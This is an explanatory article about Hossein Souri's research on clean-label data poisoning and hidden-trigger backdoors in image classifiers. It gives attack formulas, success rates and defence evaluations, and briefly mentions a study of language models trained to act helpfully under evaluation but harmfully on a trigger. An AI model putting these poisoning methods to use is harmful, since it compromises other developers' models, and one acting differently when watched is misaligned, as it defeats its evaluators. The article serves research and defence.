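# Hossein Souri and his research on data poisoning and backdoors in neural networks

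## From Maryland to Johns Hopkins, and the state of backdoor research in 2021

Hossein Souri is a machine-learning researcher who earned his doctorate at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore and joined Samsung Research America in September 2024. His best-known work is *Sleeper Agent*, a paper he and four co-authors first posted online in June 2021. It describes how to plant a hidden flaw in an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, by slightly changing correctly labelled training pictures. The classifier then works normally until someone shows it a picture with a particular small patch.

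This kind of research is called data poisoning. Developers collect many of their training pictures from the web, automatically and with little inspection, so an outsider may be able to get altered pictures into the data by posting them online. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 28 organisations that feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine-learning systems.

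### Education and collaborators

The first research post listed on Souri's home page is an assistantship at the University of Tehran from 2016 to 2018. In August 2018 he moved to the University of Maryland, College Park, for a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering, and worked as a research assistant at its Institute for Advanced Computer Studies. He started at Johns Hopkins in August 2020. His home page and CV both list his doctorate under computer science, although his adviser, Rama Chellappa, holds his primary appointments in electrical and computer engineering and in biomedical engineering, according to Academia Europaea's *Rama Chellappa*.

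Chellappa, a pioneer of face recognition, had spent 29 years at Maryland. The University of Maryland's *Chellappa Named College Park Professor by President Pines* (2020) dates his move to Johns Hopkins to 1 August 2020 and mentions a new five-year Maryland appointment that would let him continue his collaborations there. Souri had published with Chellappa in 2019 and changed universities in the same month as Chellappa, so he very probably followed his adviser, though he gives no reason for the move on his home page or in his CV. Chellappa's Maryland appointment may help explain why Souri kept working with people there, but Souri's two years on the campus could be enough to explain it.

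His first papers had little to do with poisoning. With Chun Pong Lau and Chellappa, he developed ATFaceGAN, which restores photographs of faces blurred and warped by atmospheric turbulence. It won an honourable mention for best paper at a 2020 conference on face and gesture recognition. Two other projects from 2020 dealt with gender bias in face recognition and with generative adversarial networks, which are image-generating models that tend to produce too narrow a range of pictures.

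The expertise in poisoning came largely from the Maryland side. Tom Goldstein, of Maryland's computer science department, had worked on the subject since at least 2018. He is still at Maryland, where he is a professor of computer science and directs the Maryland Center for Machine Learning, according to his university page. Liam Fowl was still a student when *Sleeper Agent* appeared. According to his CV, he did his doctorate in mathematics at Maryland from 2016 to 2022, under Goldstein and the mathematician Wojciech Czaja. He later went to Google, and was working at its New York office when he co-wrote *3D Gaussian Splatting with Normal Information for Mesh Extraction and Improved Rendering* (Krishnan, Fowl and Duraiswami, 2025), which describes a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes.

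Micah Goldblum had the same two doctoral advisers as Fowl and finished his doctorate in 2020. He worked in Maryland's computer science department, then became a postdoctoral fellow at New York University, which is his affiliation on the 2022 conference version of *Sleeper Agent*. According to Columbia Engineering, he joined Columbia University as an assistant professor in July 2024. His Columbia University page lists his department as electrical engineering, but his Columbia Engineering directory entry lists it as computer science.

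### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Suppose a company wants a classifier that tells dogs from cats and other animals. The classifier is a neural network, a function that computes a score for each class from an image's pixel values, using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters using labelled pictures. For each picture, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the right answer. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. The training program moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new batches of pictures many thousands of times.

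Every training picture affects the model's parameters, so a person who controls some of the pictures can influence how they change. Data poisoning means altering part of the training data so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker might want the company's model to classify dogs as cats, but only when a small coloured patch, called the trigger, appears in the photograph. Dogs are the source class and cats are the target class. The attack success rate is the share of patched dog photographs that the model classifies as cats. The model performs as well as it should on photographs without the patch, so the company's usual accuracy tests don't reveal the attack.

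BadNets, a well-known backdoor attack from 2017, did this crudely. It pasted the trigger onto pictures of the source class and labelled them as the target class, so that the network learned to associate the trigger with the target class. Anyone who browsed the data could find the mislabelled images, such as a dog with a coloured square on it labelled "cat".

In a clean-label attack, the altered pictures have correct labels. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a cat, the base sample, and changes its pixels so slightly that a person still sees a cat and labels it "cat". A perturbation bound limits how much each pixel value can change. With a bound of 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. A hidden-trigger attack also keeps the patch out of the training data, and the attacker reveals it only once the model is in use. The poison budget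 is the number or share of training pictures the attacker may alter, often 1% of the training set or less.

To work out which changes to make, the attacker needs a network to practise on, called the surrogate model. The company's network is the victim model. The setting is gray-box if the attacker knows the victim model's architecture (the layout of its layers) but not its parameters, and black-box if the attacker knows neither.

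How the victim trains also matters a great deal. Many developers use transfer learning, in which they download a network that someone else has trained, keep most of it frozen, and retrain only the last layer on their own pictures. The frozen layers give the attacker a fixed target. Training from scratch starts from random parameter values, so every layer is learned from data that includes the poisoned pictures.

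Two image datasets recur in this research. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. ImageNet has over a million larger images in 1,000 classes. Testing an attack properly requires training many new victim networks, so most detailed comparisons use the smaller CIFAR-10. Researchers treat success on ImageNet as evidence that a method can handle realistic amounts of data.

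### What attackers could do by 2021

Clean-label poisoning of neural networks became a serious prospect with Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, a paper on which Goldstein was the last-named author. The attack has no trigger. It aims at one photograph chosen beforehand, say a particular dog that should pass as a cat. The method, feature collision, exploits the fact that a network's later layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and that the last layer decides on the basis of those features alone. Let *f* be the function that computes them, *t* the dog photograph and *b* an ordinary cat photograph. The attacker looks for a poisoned image *p* that solves

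$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2 .$$

The first term pulls the image's features towards those of the dog, the second keeps its pixels close to those of the cat, and β sets the balance. Because the pixels barely change, a human labeller sees a cat. When the last layer is trained to classify this image as a cat, its boundary between the classes shifts, and the dog photograph is classified as a cat too.

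In transfer learning, Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times on a network that separated dogs from fish, using a single poisoned picture each time, and it always worked. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. They conceded that the setting was favourable, because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training pictures (1,801) and could fit all of them.

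When they retrained all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, a single poison was no longer enough. The early layers changed during retraining, and the poisoned image's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's stayed where they had been. The attack needed about 50 poisons, each overlaid with a faint copy of the target image, to succeed around 60% of the time, and the victim network still started from pretrained weights.

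Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned feature collision into a backdoor. Their poisoned images look like the target class, such as cats, but have features close to those of source-class images, such as dogs, with a trigger patch added. They varied the source images and the position of the patch while making the poisons so that the trigger would work on new photographs. In the main test, they added 100 poisons to 800 clean ImageNet pictures of the target class and retrained the last layer of an existing network to separate the two classes. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 98%, but accuracy on source-class pictures with the patch, which covered less than 2% of the image, fell from about 99% to 44%. An existing method for detecting poisoned data found none of the poisons in eight of the ten class pairs they tried.

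Saha and colleagues' own results showed the weakness. In a variant of the experiment, when they retrained three layers instead of one, accuracy on patched pictures rose from 50% to 65%, meaning the attack was less effective. They had expected this, since the features they aimed at were no longer fixed. Souri, Fowl and colleagues later objected in *Sleeper Agent* that the method needs a fixed pretrained model known to the attacker, and that it works only for hand-selected pairs of classes. The first objection is fair, but the second is hard to reconcile with the 2019 figures, in which the attack worked about as well on random pairs as on hand-picked ones.

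Other work attacked networks trained from scratch. This is difficult because the attacker has to choose pixel changes by their effect on a network that has not been trained yet, and whose parameters will depend on those changes. An exact solution would require tracing the effect of every pixel through the whole training run, which is infeasible for a deep network. *MetaPoison* (2020), with Fowl among its authors, instead simulated a few steps of training at a time. It was the first clean-label attack to succeed against networks trained from random starting values, but it required a lot of computation.

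The cheaper answer came from Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, and *Sleeper Agent* builds directly on it. An attacker who could put the dog photograph into the training set with the label "cat" would have no problem: the gradient from that one example would teach the network the error. Clean-label rules forbid it. But the attacker can compute that gradient on a surrogate and then adjust a set of real cat pictures until their combined gradient points the same way. This is gradient matching. If *g*<sub>adv</sub> is the gradient the attacker would like the victim to follow and *g*<sub>poison</sub> is the summed gradient of the poisoned pictures under their correct labels, the attacker minimises

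$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_{\text{poison}}}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poison}}\|},$$

which is zero when the two point in exactly the same direction. The victim then learns the attacker's error in the course of learning to recognise cats.

Geiping and colleagues proved that, if the victim's training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's and the training steps are small enough, ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. This is a strong assumption, because the attacker aligns the gradients for one set of parameters and the victim's network passes through many others during training. In practice, the gradients stayed aligned well enough for the attack to work. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network trained from scratch, compared with 42.5% for *MetaPoison* and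 1.25% for the feature-collision objective from *Poison Frogs*. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the pictures within a bound of 8 succeeded 80% of the time. Making an ImageNet poison took under four hours on one graphics processor, against an estimated 500 days or more with *MetaPoison*. Results were weaker in the black-box setting. In five runs on a Google cloud service, the attacker's label was always among the model's top five guesses but came first only once.

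These attacks still targeted one photograph at a time, and attacks of that type can be brittle. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target photograph left to right, the success rate of feature collision dropped to 7%. A trigger has an advantage here because the attacker does not have to know in advance which picture of which dog the model will be given.

The flip test was part of a wider effort to test how reliable the published success rates were. Schwarzschild and colleagues, including Goldblum and Goldstein, first reproduced four attacks under roughly their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. The hidden-trigger attack's success rate fell from 69% in its original setting to as little as 18% when the victim was a ResNet-18. Some supposedly clean-label images were visibly damaged, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable.

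They then tested the attacks under the same conditions, with a bound of 8, equal limits on the number of poisons, and randomly drawn classes and images. For victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned pictures, *Witches' Brew* succeeded in 26% of trials and the hidden-trigger attack in 2.67%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 32% and zero. The bound was half of what Saha and colleagues had mostly used, which made the test harder, but *Witches' Brew* faced the same bound. The hidden-trigger attack more likely did poorly because a poison made to collide with certain features loses its effect when the network can learn different ones, as the *Poison Frogs* experiments had already shown.

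In early 2021, an attacker could make a network trained from scratch misclassify a single chosen photograph, or could hide a reusable trigger from a victim who retrained only the top layers of a known network. Nobody had a hidden trigger that worked reliably on a network trained from scratch.

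## Sleeper Agent: a hidden backdoor in networks trained from scratch, 2021–2022

*Sleeper Agent* was the first hidden-trigger attack to work against networks trained from scratch. It appeared as a preprint in 2021, then in 2022 as a poster at an ICML workshop on adversarial machine learning and in its final version at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. A footnote credits Souri and Fowl equally as first authors. Fowl had more relevant experience, having already co-written *MetaPoison* and *Witches' Brew*.

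The US military funded part of the work on Sleeper Agent. The paper acknowledges two contracts under GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that funded work on defending machine-learning systems against deliberate attack. It also acknowledges DARPA's programme for young faculty, the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation, and the banks JP Morgan Chase and Capital One.

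*Sleeper Agent* is a different paper from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts that in the Anthropic paper, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave helpfully during evaluation and harmfully when, for example, the prompt gave a particular year.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker in *Sleeper Agent* can post slightly altered images where the victim will collect them, and can later add a patch to an image that the trained model will classify. The attacker cannot change labels, interfere with training or look inside the victim's model. In the strictest version of the threat model, the attacker also does not know the victim's architecture or training settings.

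In the experiments, the surrogate model trains on the same dataset as the victim, and the attacker picks the pictures to alter from that whole dataset. This gives the attacker an advantage over someone who posts pictures on social media, who would know only part of what a company's software gathers.

The attacker's task has two levels, one inside the other. Suppose the training set has *N* pictures *x<sub>i</sub>* with labels *y<sub>i</sub>*, and the attacker adds a small change *δ<sub>i</sub>* to a few of them. Let *F* be the network, *θ* its parameters, *L* the loss, *p* the patch, *y<sub>t</sub>* the target label and *D<sub>s</sub>* the pictures of the source class. The attacker wants to solve

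$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\Big[L\big(F(x+p;\,\theta(\delta)),\,y_t\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\,\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

while keeping every change within the perturbation bound and leaving all but a small share of the pictures alone. The second expression describes the victim, who trains on the altered data in good faith and ends up with the parameters *θ*(*δ*). The first describes the attacker, who wants the network with those parameters to have a low loss when it classifies a patched dog as a cat.

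The attacker cannot solve this directly because *θ*(*δ*) exists only after training and differentiating through the whole training run is infeasible, as it was for earlier attacks on networks trained from scratch.

*Sleeper Agent* uses gradient matching, the method of *Witches' Brew*. It adjusts the poisoned pictures using a surrogate network to minimise the matching loss, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the adversarial gradient and the training gradient. The adversarial gradient is the one the attacker would like the victim network to follow, and the training gradient is computed from the poisoned pictures with their correct labels.

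In a network with only two parameters, the adversarial gradient might be (3, 4) and the training gradient (4, 3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the matching loss is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Because the gradients point in almost the same direction, a small training step that lowers the loss on the poisoned cats also lowers the attacker's loss. If the training gradient were (−4, 3), the cosine would be 0 and the matching loss 1, and a small step on the poisons would barely change the attacker's loss.

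*Witches' Brew* computed the adversarial gradient from a single photograph and did poorly when the attacker wanted several photographs misclassified at once. *Sleeper Agent* averages the gradient over pictures of many different dogs that share only the patch, and the network has to learn an error that carries over to dogs it has never seen. Gradient matching alone did not achieve this very often, so *Sleeper Agent* adds two techniques.

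### Choosing the images and retraining the surrogate

The first technique is to poison the target-class pictures with the largest gradients on the surrogate, on the reasoning that these have the most influence on training. Gradient size matters partly because the matching loss divides out the length of each gradient and so measures only direction. A cat picture that the network already classifies with confidence produces a tiny gradient, which will hardly move the victim's parameters, however good the match.

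The second is to retrain the surrogate while making the poisons. At the start, the surrogate has seen only clean data, but the victim will train on poisoned data, so its parameters will develop differently. Poisons tuned to a clean network may fit that network too closely and fail on the victim's. Sleeper Agent periodically retrains the surrogate on a dataset that includes the current poisons, then keeps adjusting the poisons with the new parameters.

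They measured the contribution of each technique on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, altering 1% of the training pictures within a bound of 16:

| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gradient matching alone | 33.95% |
| With retraining | 59.42% |
| With image selection | 63.49% |
| With both | 85.27% |

The combined gain is almost the sum of the two separate gains, so the techniques probably solve separate problems. Souri and his coauthors write that together they boost success by more than 250%, but this wording is loose. Success rises to about 2.5 times its earlier level, an increase of about 150%. All four figures depend on varying the position of the patch. With the patch always in the bottom right corner and neither technique in use, the success rate was only 19.25%.

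Retraining the surrogate four times was about enough. Eight rounds raised success only to 86.48%, at a much higher computing cost.

*Sleeper Agent* also reports the cosine between the two gradients while a victim network was training. The cosine was much higher for poisons made with both techniques than for poisons made with neither. This is useful evidence because the proof in *Witches' Brew* depends on the gradients staying aligned.

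### How well it worked

In the main experiment, the attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, all from the target class and making up a tenth of it. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on this data assigned about 85.3% of patched source-class pictures to the target class and classified about 13% correctly. It assigned few to any other class, so the patch did more than cause random errors.

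Ordinary accuracy fell from 92.31% to 92.16%, or about 15 extra mistakes in 10,000 pictures. Accuracy on source-class pictures without the patch fell by just under one percentage point. The attack's success rate was 72.92% on MobileNetV2 and 75.15% on VGG11, two other architectures.

The attack needs fairly large changes to quite a few pictures. The success rate was 72.48% with 250 poisoned pictures, about 50% with 100, and about 25% with 50. It also fell with tighter perturbation bounds, to 55.75% at a bound of 10 and 37.32% at 8. Souri and his coauthors tested smaller bounds because earlier research had found that people can spot poisoned pictures. An attacker who wants to escape careful human inspection may therefore have to accept a success rate much lower than 85%.

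The trigger was an easily visible 8-by-8-pixel patch that covered a sixteenth of each 32-by-32-pixel image. Its pattern mattered little, and randomly generated patches had an average success rate of 82.05%. The poisoned images did not have to come from the target class. When Sleeper Agent selected the highest-gradient images from all ten classes, the success rate was 41.90% with 1% of the data poisoned and 66.51% with 3%.

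Individual runs varied widely around these averages. Souri and his coauthors warn that results ranged from almost every patched picture being misclassified to low success, and they attribute this largely to which classes were drawn at random. Some classes contain very large objects that may dominate the picture even with a patch on it. For the random patches, they give a standard error of 5.8 percentage points over 24 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs. They also report that success exceeded 95% in most trials of the full method. The average of 85% therefore seems to combine many near-complete successes with a few bad failures, and an attacker who needs one particular pair of classes cannot count on reaching it.

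On ImageNet, the attacker altered 0.05% of the training pictures, and the attack succeeded 44% of the time on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2. Chance would be about 0.1% with 1,000 classes. The ResNet-18 rate was 22% without retraining, 27.33% with 250 poisoned pictures, and 28% with a bound of 8. These results are much weaker than those on CIFAR-10, but they show that gradient matching can plant a reusable trigger in a large dataset with very few poisons.

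On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy fell from 69.76% to 67.84% for ResNet-18 and from 71.88% to 68.60% for MobileNetV2, a larger drop than on CIFAR-10. The poison may not be the cause. The clean figures match the published accuracies of ready-made networks in torchvision, the software library that supplied the starting surrogates, but Souri and his co-authors trained the victims with their own settings.

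Souri and his colleagues also compared their attack with two older ones, using the same class pairs, poison budget and perturbation bound, and victim networks trained from scratch. Averaged over three architectures, *Sleeper Agent* succeeded 80.47% of the time, compared with 4.09% for the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues and 3.66% for a clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues, which puts a visible patch on the training pictures. *Sleeper Agent* was clearly the most effective under these conditions, but the conditions favored it. Saha and colleagues had designed their attack for transfer learning, and Souri's team had to fade Turner and colleagues' patch to keep it within the perturbation bound.

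### When the attacker does not know the victim

The 85% figure is a gray-box result, since the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture. That setting is easier for the attacker than the paper's threat model, in which the attacker knows nothing about the victim's network. When Souri and his coauthors made poisons on a single ResNet-18 and tested them on the two other architectures, the success rate fell to about 30%.

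They got better results with an ensemble, a group of surrogates whose gradients the attacker matches together. Poisons that work on several different networks are more likely to work on another. With four surrogates, none of which had the victim's architecture, success averaged 53.60% and ranged from 42.40% against MobileNetV2 to 63.11% against ResNet-18. Adding the victim's architecture to the ensemble raised the average to 73.30%. They did not retrain the surrogates in the ensemble tests, so the method may be able to do better.

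The black-box attack worked about half the time on CIFAR-10, far better than the older attacks had done even against a known architecture. But the black-box tests mainly varied the architecture. The surrogate and victim networks were trained with much the same settings, and later work by another group suggests that these settings matter just as much as architecture.

### Did the defences cost too much?

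Souri and his co-authors tested a range of existing defences on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. They concluded that many did not reliably stop the attack, and that those that weakened it reduced accuracy too much for practitioners to want them. Their figures, which include several settings of some defences, support only part of this conclusion.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
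| None | 85.27% | 92.16% |
| Mixup (training on blended pictures) | 69.75% | 91.32% |
| STRIP (rejecting suspicious pictures in use) | 62.68% | 92.23% |
| Adversarial training | 52.83% | 88.63% |
| Spectral Signatures | 37.17% | 89.94% |
| Activation Clustering | 15.17% | 72.38% |
| Differentially private training | 13.14% | 70.00% |

Differentially private training fits the claim well. It limits each picture's influence on the parameters and adds random noise, so a few hundred poisons have little effect, but the network also learns less from the clean pictures. It cut the attack success rate to 13.14% and lowered accuracy by 22 points. Activation Clustering, which groups the training pictures by the activity they cause inside the network and discards suspicious groups, had a similar result.

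Spectral Signatures is an exception. It finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most, removes the pictures that stand out along it, and trains a new network on the rest. This cut the attack's success rate by more than half, to 37% with a standard error of ten points, and lowered accuracy by only about two points. Most developers who suspected poisoning would accept that loss, but an attack that works 37% of the time is still dangerous when the attacker can try again with another picture.

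Three further defences were less useful. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to carry a backdoor. At its mildest setting, the attack still succeeded 51.03% of the time and the network's accuracy was 80.05%. A stronger setting cut the attack's success rate to 3.35% but left accuracy at only 16.56%. Anti-Backdoor Learning tries to make the network unlearn suspicious examples, but after 20 rounds the attack still worked almost 60% of the time. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model, did not identify the backdoored class in any trial.

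Every defence that brought the attack's success rate below 37% left accuracy below 73%. This was a serious result for 2022, but narrower than the paper's claim, since Spectral Signatures offered substantial protection with a modest loss of accuracy.

### Tests by other researchers

Other groups have mostly measured lower success rates. In an appendix written in 2022 or later, *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes a test using the original code and default settings. Across 24 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 49.1% of the time against ResNet32, a network Souri and his co-authors had not used. The spread was again very wide, at 38.3 points. The appendix calls this a standard error, but 24 percentages cannot have a standard error much above 10 points, so it is almost certainly a standard deviation.

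The more damaging finding was that the success rate fell to 4.5%, with no defence, when the same researchers trained the same architecture on the same poisoned pictures with their own training settings. The rate for a network trained without the poisons was 3.0%. They attributed the drop to the training settings. If they are right, an attacker may need to know or guess how the victim trains as well as which network the victim uses. The result covers one architecture and one alternative set of settings, so it does not show that the attack usually fails when the settings change, but it is strong evidence against the claim in *Sleeper Agent* that the method works without any knowledge of the victim's training settings.

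The defence in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* also did well. It groups the training data according to whether learning from some examples helps the network with others, then discards the groups that look poisoned. When the researchers cleaned the data this way and returned to the original attack's training settings, the attack's success rate fell from 49.1% to 14.1%, and ordinary accuracy was 87.5%. Their networks had scored 89–90% under their own settings, so the loss of accuracy was probably small. This is better evidence than the Spectral Signatures result that a defence can be effective without losing much accuracy, although the attack was weaker to begin with.

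Two later papers on rival attacks include *Sleeper Agent* as a comparison. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports success rates of 61% and 71% for it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a 1% poison budget. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 61.3% with 500 poisons. The 61% and 61.3% figures are so close that they may not be independent measurements. Both are well below 85%, but the attack's success varies so much between class pairs that a different choice of classes could explain much of the gap.

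Yang and colleagues also ran the attack under tighter limits. With 20 poisons and a bound of 10 on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 0.70% of the time. The low rate is unsurprising, since Souri and his co-authors had reached only about 25% with 50 poisons and a bound of 16. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, the attack succeeded 1.00% of the time with 50 poisons. On a set of celebrity faces sorted into eight classes, it succeeded 36.10% of the time with 20 poisons.

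The attack's complete failure on a 100-class subset of ImageNet is harder to explain, because the 520 poisons and the bound of 16 were close to the conditions under which Souri and his co-authors had reported 44%. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues used a single pair of classes for each dataset. Another is that they seem to have used a faint trigger held to the same bound as the poisons, since they report results with the trigger at normal strength and at 1.5 times that strength. *Sleeper Agent* was designed for a solid, clearly visible patch, so the failure is weak evidence about how the original attack would perform on large images.

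Their own newer attack adds a faint checkerboard pattern to pictures of the target class and needs no surrogate model. With 20 altered CIFAR-10 pictures, it succeeded 95.72% of the time on pictures from any class, whereas *Sleeper Agent* works for one source class at a time. Making the poisons took less than a tenth of a second, compared with roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand seconds for *Sleeper Agent* and other attacks that depend on a surrogate. The Spectral Signatures defense found none of the checkerboard poisons. The new attack's trigger appears faintly in the training data, so it is not a hidden-trigger attack in the sense that *Sleeper Agent* is.

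There is less recent evidence on defences. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper published in November by much the same group, tested a new detector on twelve backdoor attacks, which did not include *Sleeper Agent*. The detector found more than 99.5% of the poisoned pictures on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. It compares each picture's features with those of a few trusted pictures and looks for a shift that many suspicious pictures share. Poisons that all carry the same trigger might well produce such a shift. It is unclear whether gradient-matched poisons do, because each one has its own pixel changes and none contains the patch.

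*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) notes that the published code for *Sleeper Agent* is incompatible with the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which most work on clean-label poisoning uses. Researchers have to run the attack separately, which may have kept it out of some comparisons.

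## Backdoors in federated learning and poisons made with diffusion models, 2022–2024

In federated learning, an attacker can take part in the training itself, whereas the attacker in *Sleeper Agent* can only post pictures and wait for someone to train on them. Yuxin Wen, Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2022) designed a backdoor attack for this setting in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, which they presented at an ICML workshop. Wen and Geiping, both of Maryland, are joint first authors, and Souri is fourth of seven authors.

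### Backdoors that outlast other users' updates

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays on people's own devices. A phone maker might use it to improve word suggestions without collecting what its customers type. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a group of users. Each user's device trains the model for a few steps on its own data and sends back the new parameters. In federated averaging, the most common method, the server then takes the mean. If *n* users take part in round *i* and user *u* sends back the parameters *θ*<sub>*i*+1,*u*</sub>, the new shared model is

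$$\theta_{i+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\theta_{i+1,u}.$$

A malicious user could send back parameters so extreme that they outweigh everyone else's. Servers therefore often cap the size of each user's update, a defence known as norm-bounding. If one user in ten is malicious, the attack can then move the average only a little, and honest users' updates in later rounds tend to erase the backdoor.

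Earlier attackers chose the update that worked best immediately. Wen and colleagues chose one that would still work several rounds later. Their attacker simulates the next *k* rounds of training and looks for the malicious parameters *θ*<sub>mal</sub> that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[L_{\text{adv}}\big(D_b,\theta_i(\theta_{\text{mal}})\big) + L\big(D_c,\theta_i(\theta_{\text{mal}})\big)\Big],$$

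where *θ<sub>i</sub>*(*θ*<sub>mal</sub>) is the shared model *i* rounds later. The loss *L*<sub>adv</sub> is low when the model gives the attacker's label to pictures with the trigger, *D<sub>b</sub>*. The loss *L* is low when it classifies clean pictures, *D<sub>c</sub>*, correctly.

The attacker cannot see other users' data, so it simulates a few of those users with random batches of its own pictures. This worked even when the attacker had only 100 pictures and each honest user had 500. *MetaPoison* also simulated a few steps of training, but the federated attacker has an easier task because the server sends every participant the current parameters. The attacker can also train directly on pictures with the trigger, since nobody inspects them.

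In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the server collected 20,000 contributions over 2,000 rounds. The attacker made 100 of them, in rounds chosen at random from the first 500. At the end of training, the shared model gave the attacker's label to 60% of triggered pictures, compared with 20% for an earlier attack method.

Those two figures seem to come from a single run. Averaged over five runs and the whole period after the last malicious update, the figures were 73.75% and 47.55%, a smaller gap. The attack was also much better at making a model suggest a chosen word after a trigger phrase, averaging 31.26% compared with 10.97% for the earlier attack. In a tweet sentiment test, it was only three points ahead.

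The attack weakened as the server averaged more users per round. With more than 20 users, the attacker needed more than 100 malicious rounds. A service that averages updates from hundreds of phones at a time would probably be much harder to attack this way.

Wen and colleagues built the attack to get past the caps on updates that industrial systems use, and they write that it does not break other defences. Their tests mostly support this. Krum and Multi-Krum, which reject updates that lie far from the others, were very effective against it, as was replacing the mean of each parameter with the median. However, all three noticeably reduced the model's accuracy at its ordinary task. Trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging, reduced accuracy less, but it only made the backdoor fade sooner and did not stop the attack.

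### Making pictures to poison

Souri led the work on the next attack, Guided Diffusion Poisoning (GDP), which returned to poisoned pictures and networks trained from scratch. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) builds on a finding in *Sleeper Agent* that some base samples make far stronger poisons than others. GDP generates new base samples, whereas *Sleeper Agent* could choose only among existing pictures.

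It makes them with a diffusion model, which learns to create images by removing noise. To train one, a program takes a real picture *x*<sub>0</sub> and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The number *α<sub>t</sub>* shrinks from near 1 to near 0 as the step number *t* rises, so the picture gradually disappears. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in *x<sub>t</sub>*. Given its estimate *ε̂*, the program can work out roughly what the clean picture looked like:

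$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat{\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

Suppose *α<sub>t</sub>* is 0.64, a pixel's true value is 0.5 and the noise added to it is 1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the network estimates the noise correctly, the program recovers (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. To create a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, makes a rough guess at a clean picture, mixes back in slightly less noise than before, and repeats until no noise is left.

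Guidance steers this process towards pictures with a chosen property. GDP uses a method called universal guidance, which Arpit Bansal, the second author, had developed with several of the same colleagues. At each step, the program computes a loss *ℓ* on its rough guess and replaces the noise estimate with

$$\hat{\varepsilon} + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell(\hat{x}_0),$$

where *s* is the strength of the guidance. The gradient gives the pixel changes that would raise the loss. Because the program now counts those changes as noise, it removes them, and the loss falls.

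GDP combines a classification loss with a poisoning loss. If the attacker wants poisoned cats, the classification loss keeps the picture recognisable as a cat to an existing classifier. The poisoning loss is based on the matching loss of *Witches' Brew* or *Sleeper Agent*. Souri and colleagues weight it very lightly, because strong guidance would spoil the picture or turn the cat into a dog, and the poison would no longer be clean-label. When the attacker targets one particular photograph, the generated pictures pick up some of its colours but still belong to their own class.

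Weak guidance produces images that are only close to effective poisons, so the attacker then runs *Witches' Brew* or *Sleeper Agent* on them, changing their pixels within the usual perturbation bound. Because each image starts from random noise, some are still poor poisons. The attacker therefore generates more images than the poison budget allows, keeps those with the lowest poisoning loss, and replaces randomly chosen real images of the same class with them.

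The bound limits how far a poison can differ from the generated picture, which can be anything that looks like a cat. In *Sleeper Agent*, every poison has to stay close to a real photograph. A bound of 16 therefore gives GDP more freedom than it gives the attacks Souri and colleagues compare it with.

### Results with 25 to 100 poisons

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a bound of 16, and ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch. Fifty pictures are 0.1% of the training set.

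| Attack | Success with 25 poisons | Success with 50 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| *Witches' Brew*, aimed at one photograph | 0% | 20% |
| GDP, aimed at one photograph | 30% | 70% |
| *Sleeper Agent*, backdoor | 13.44% | 29.11% |
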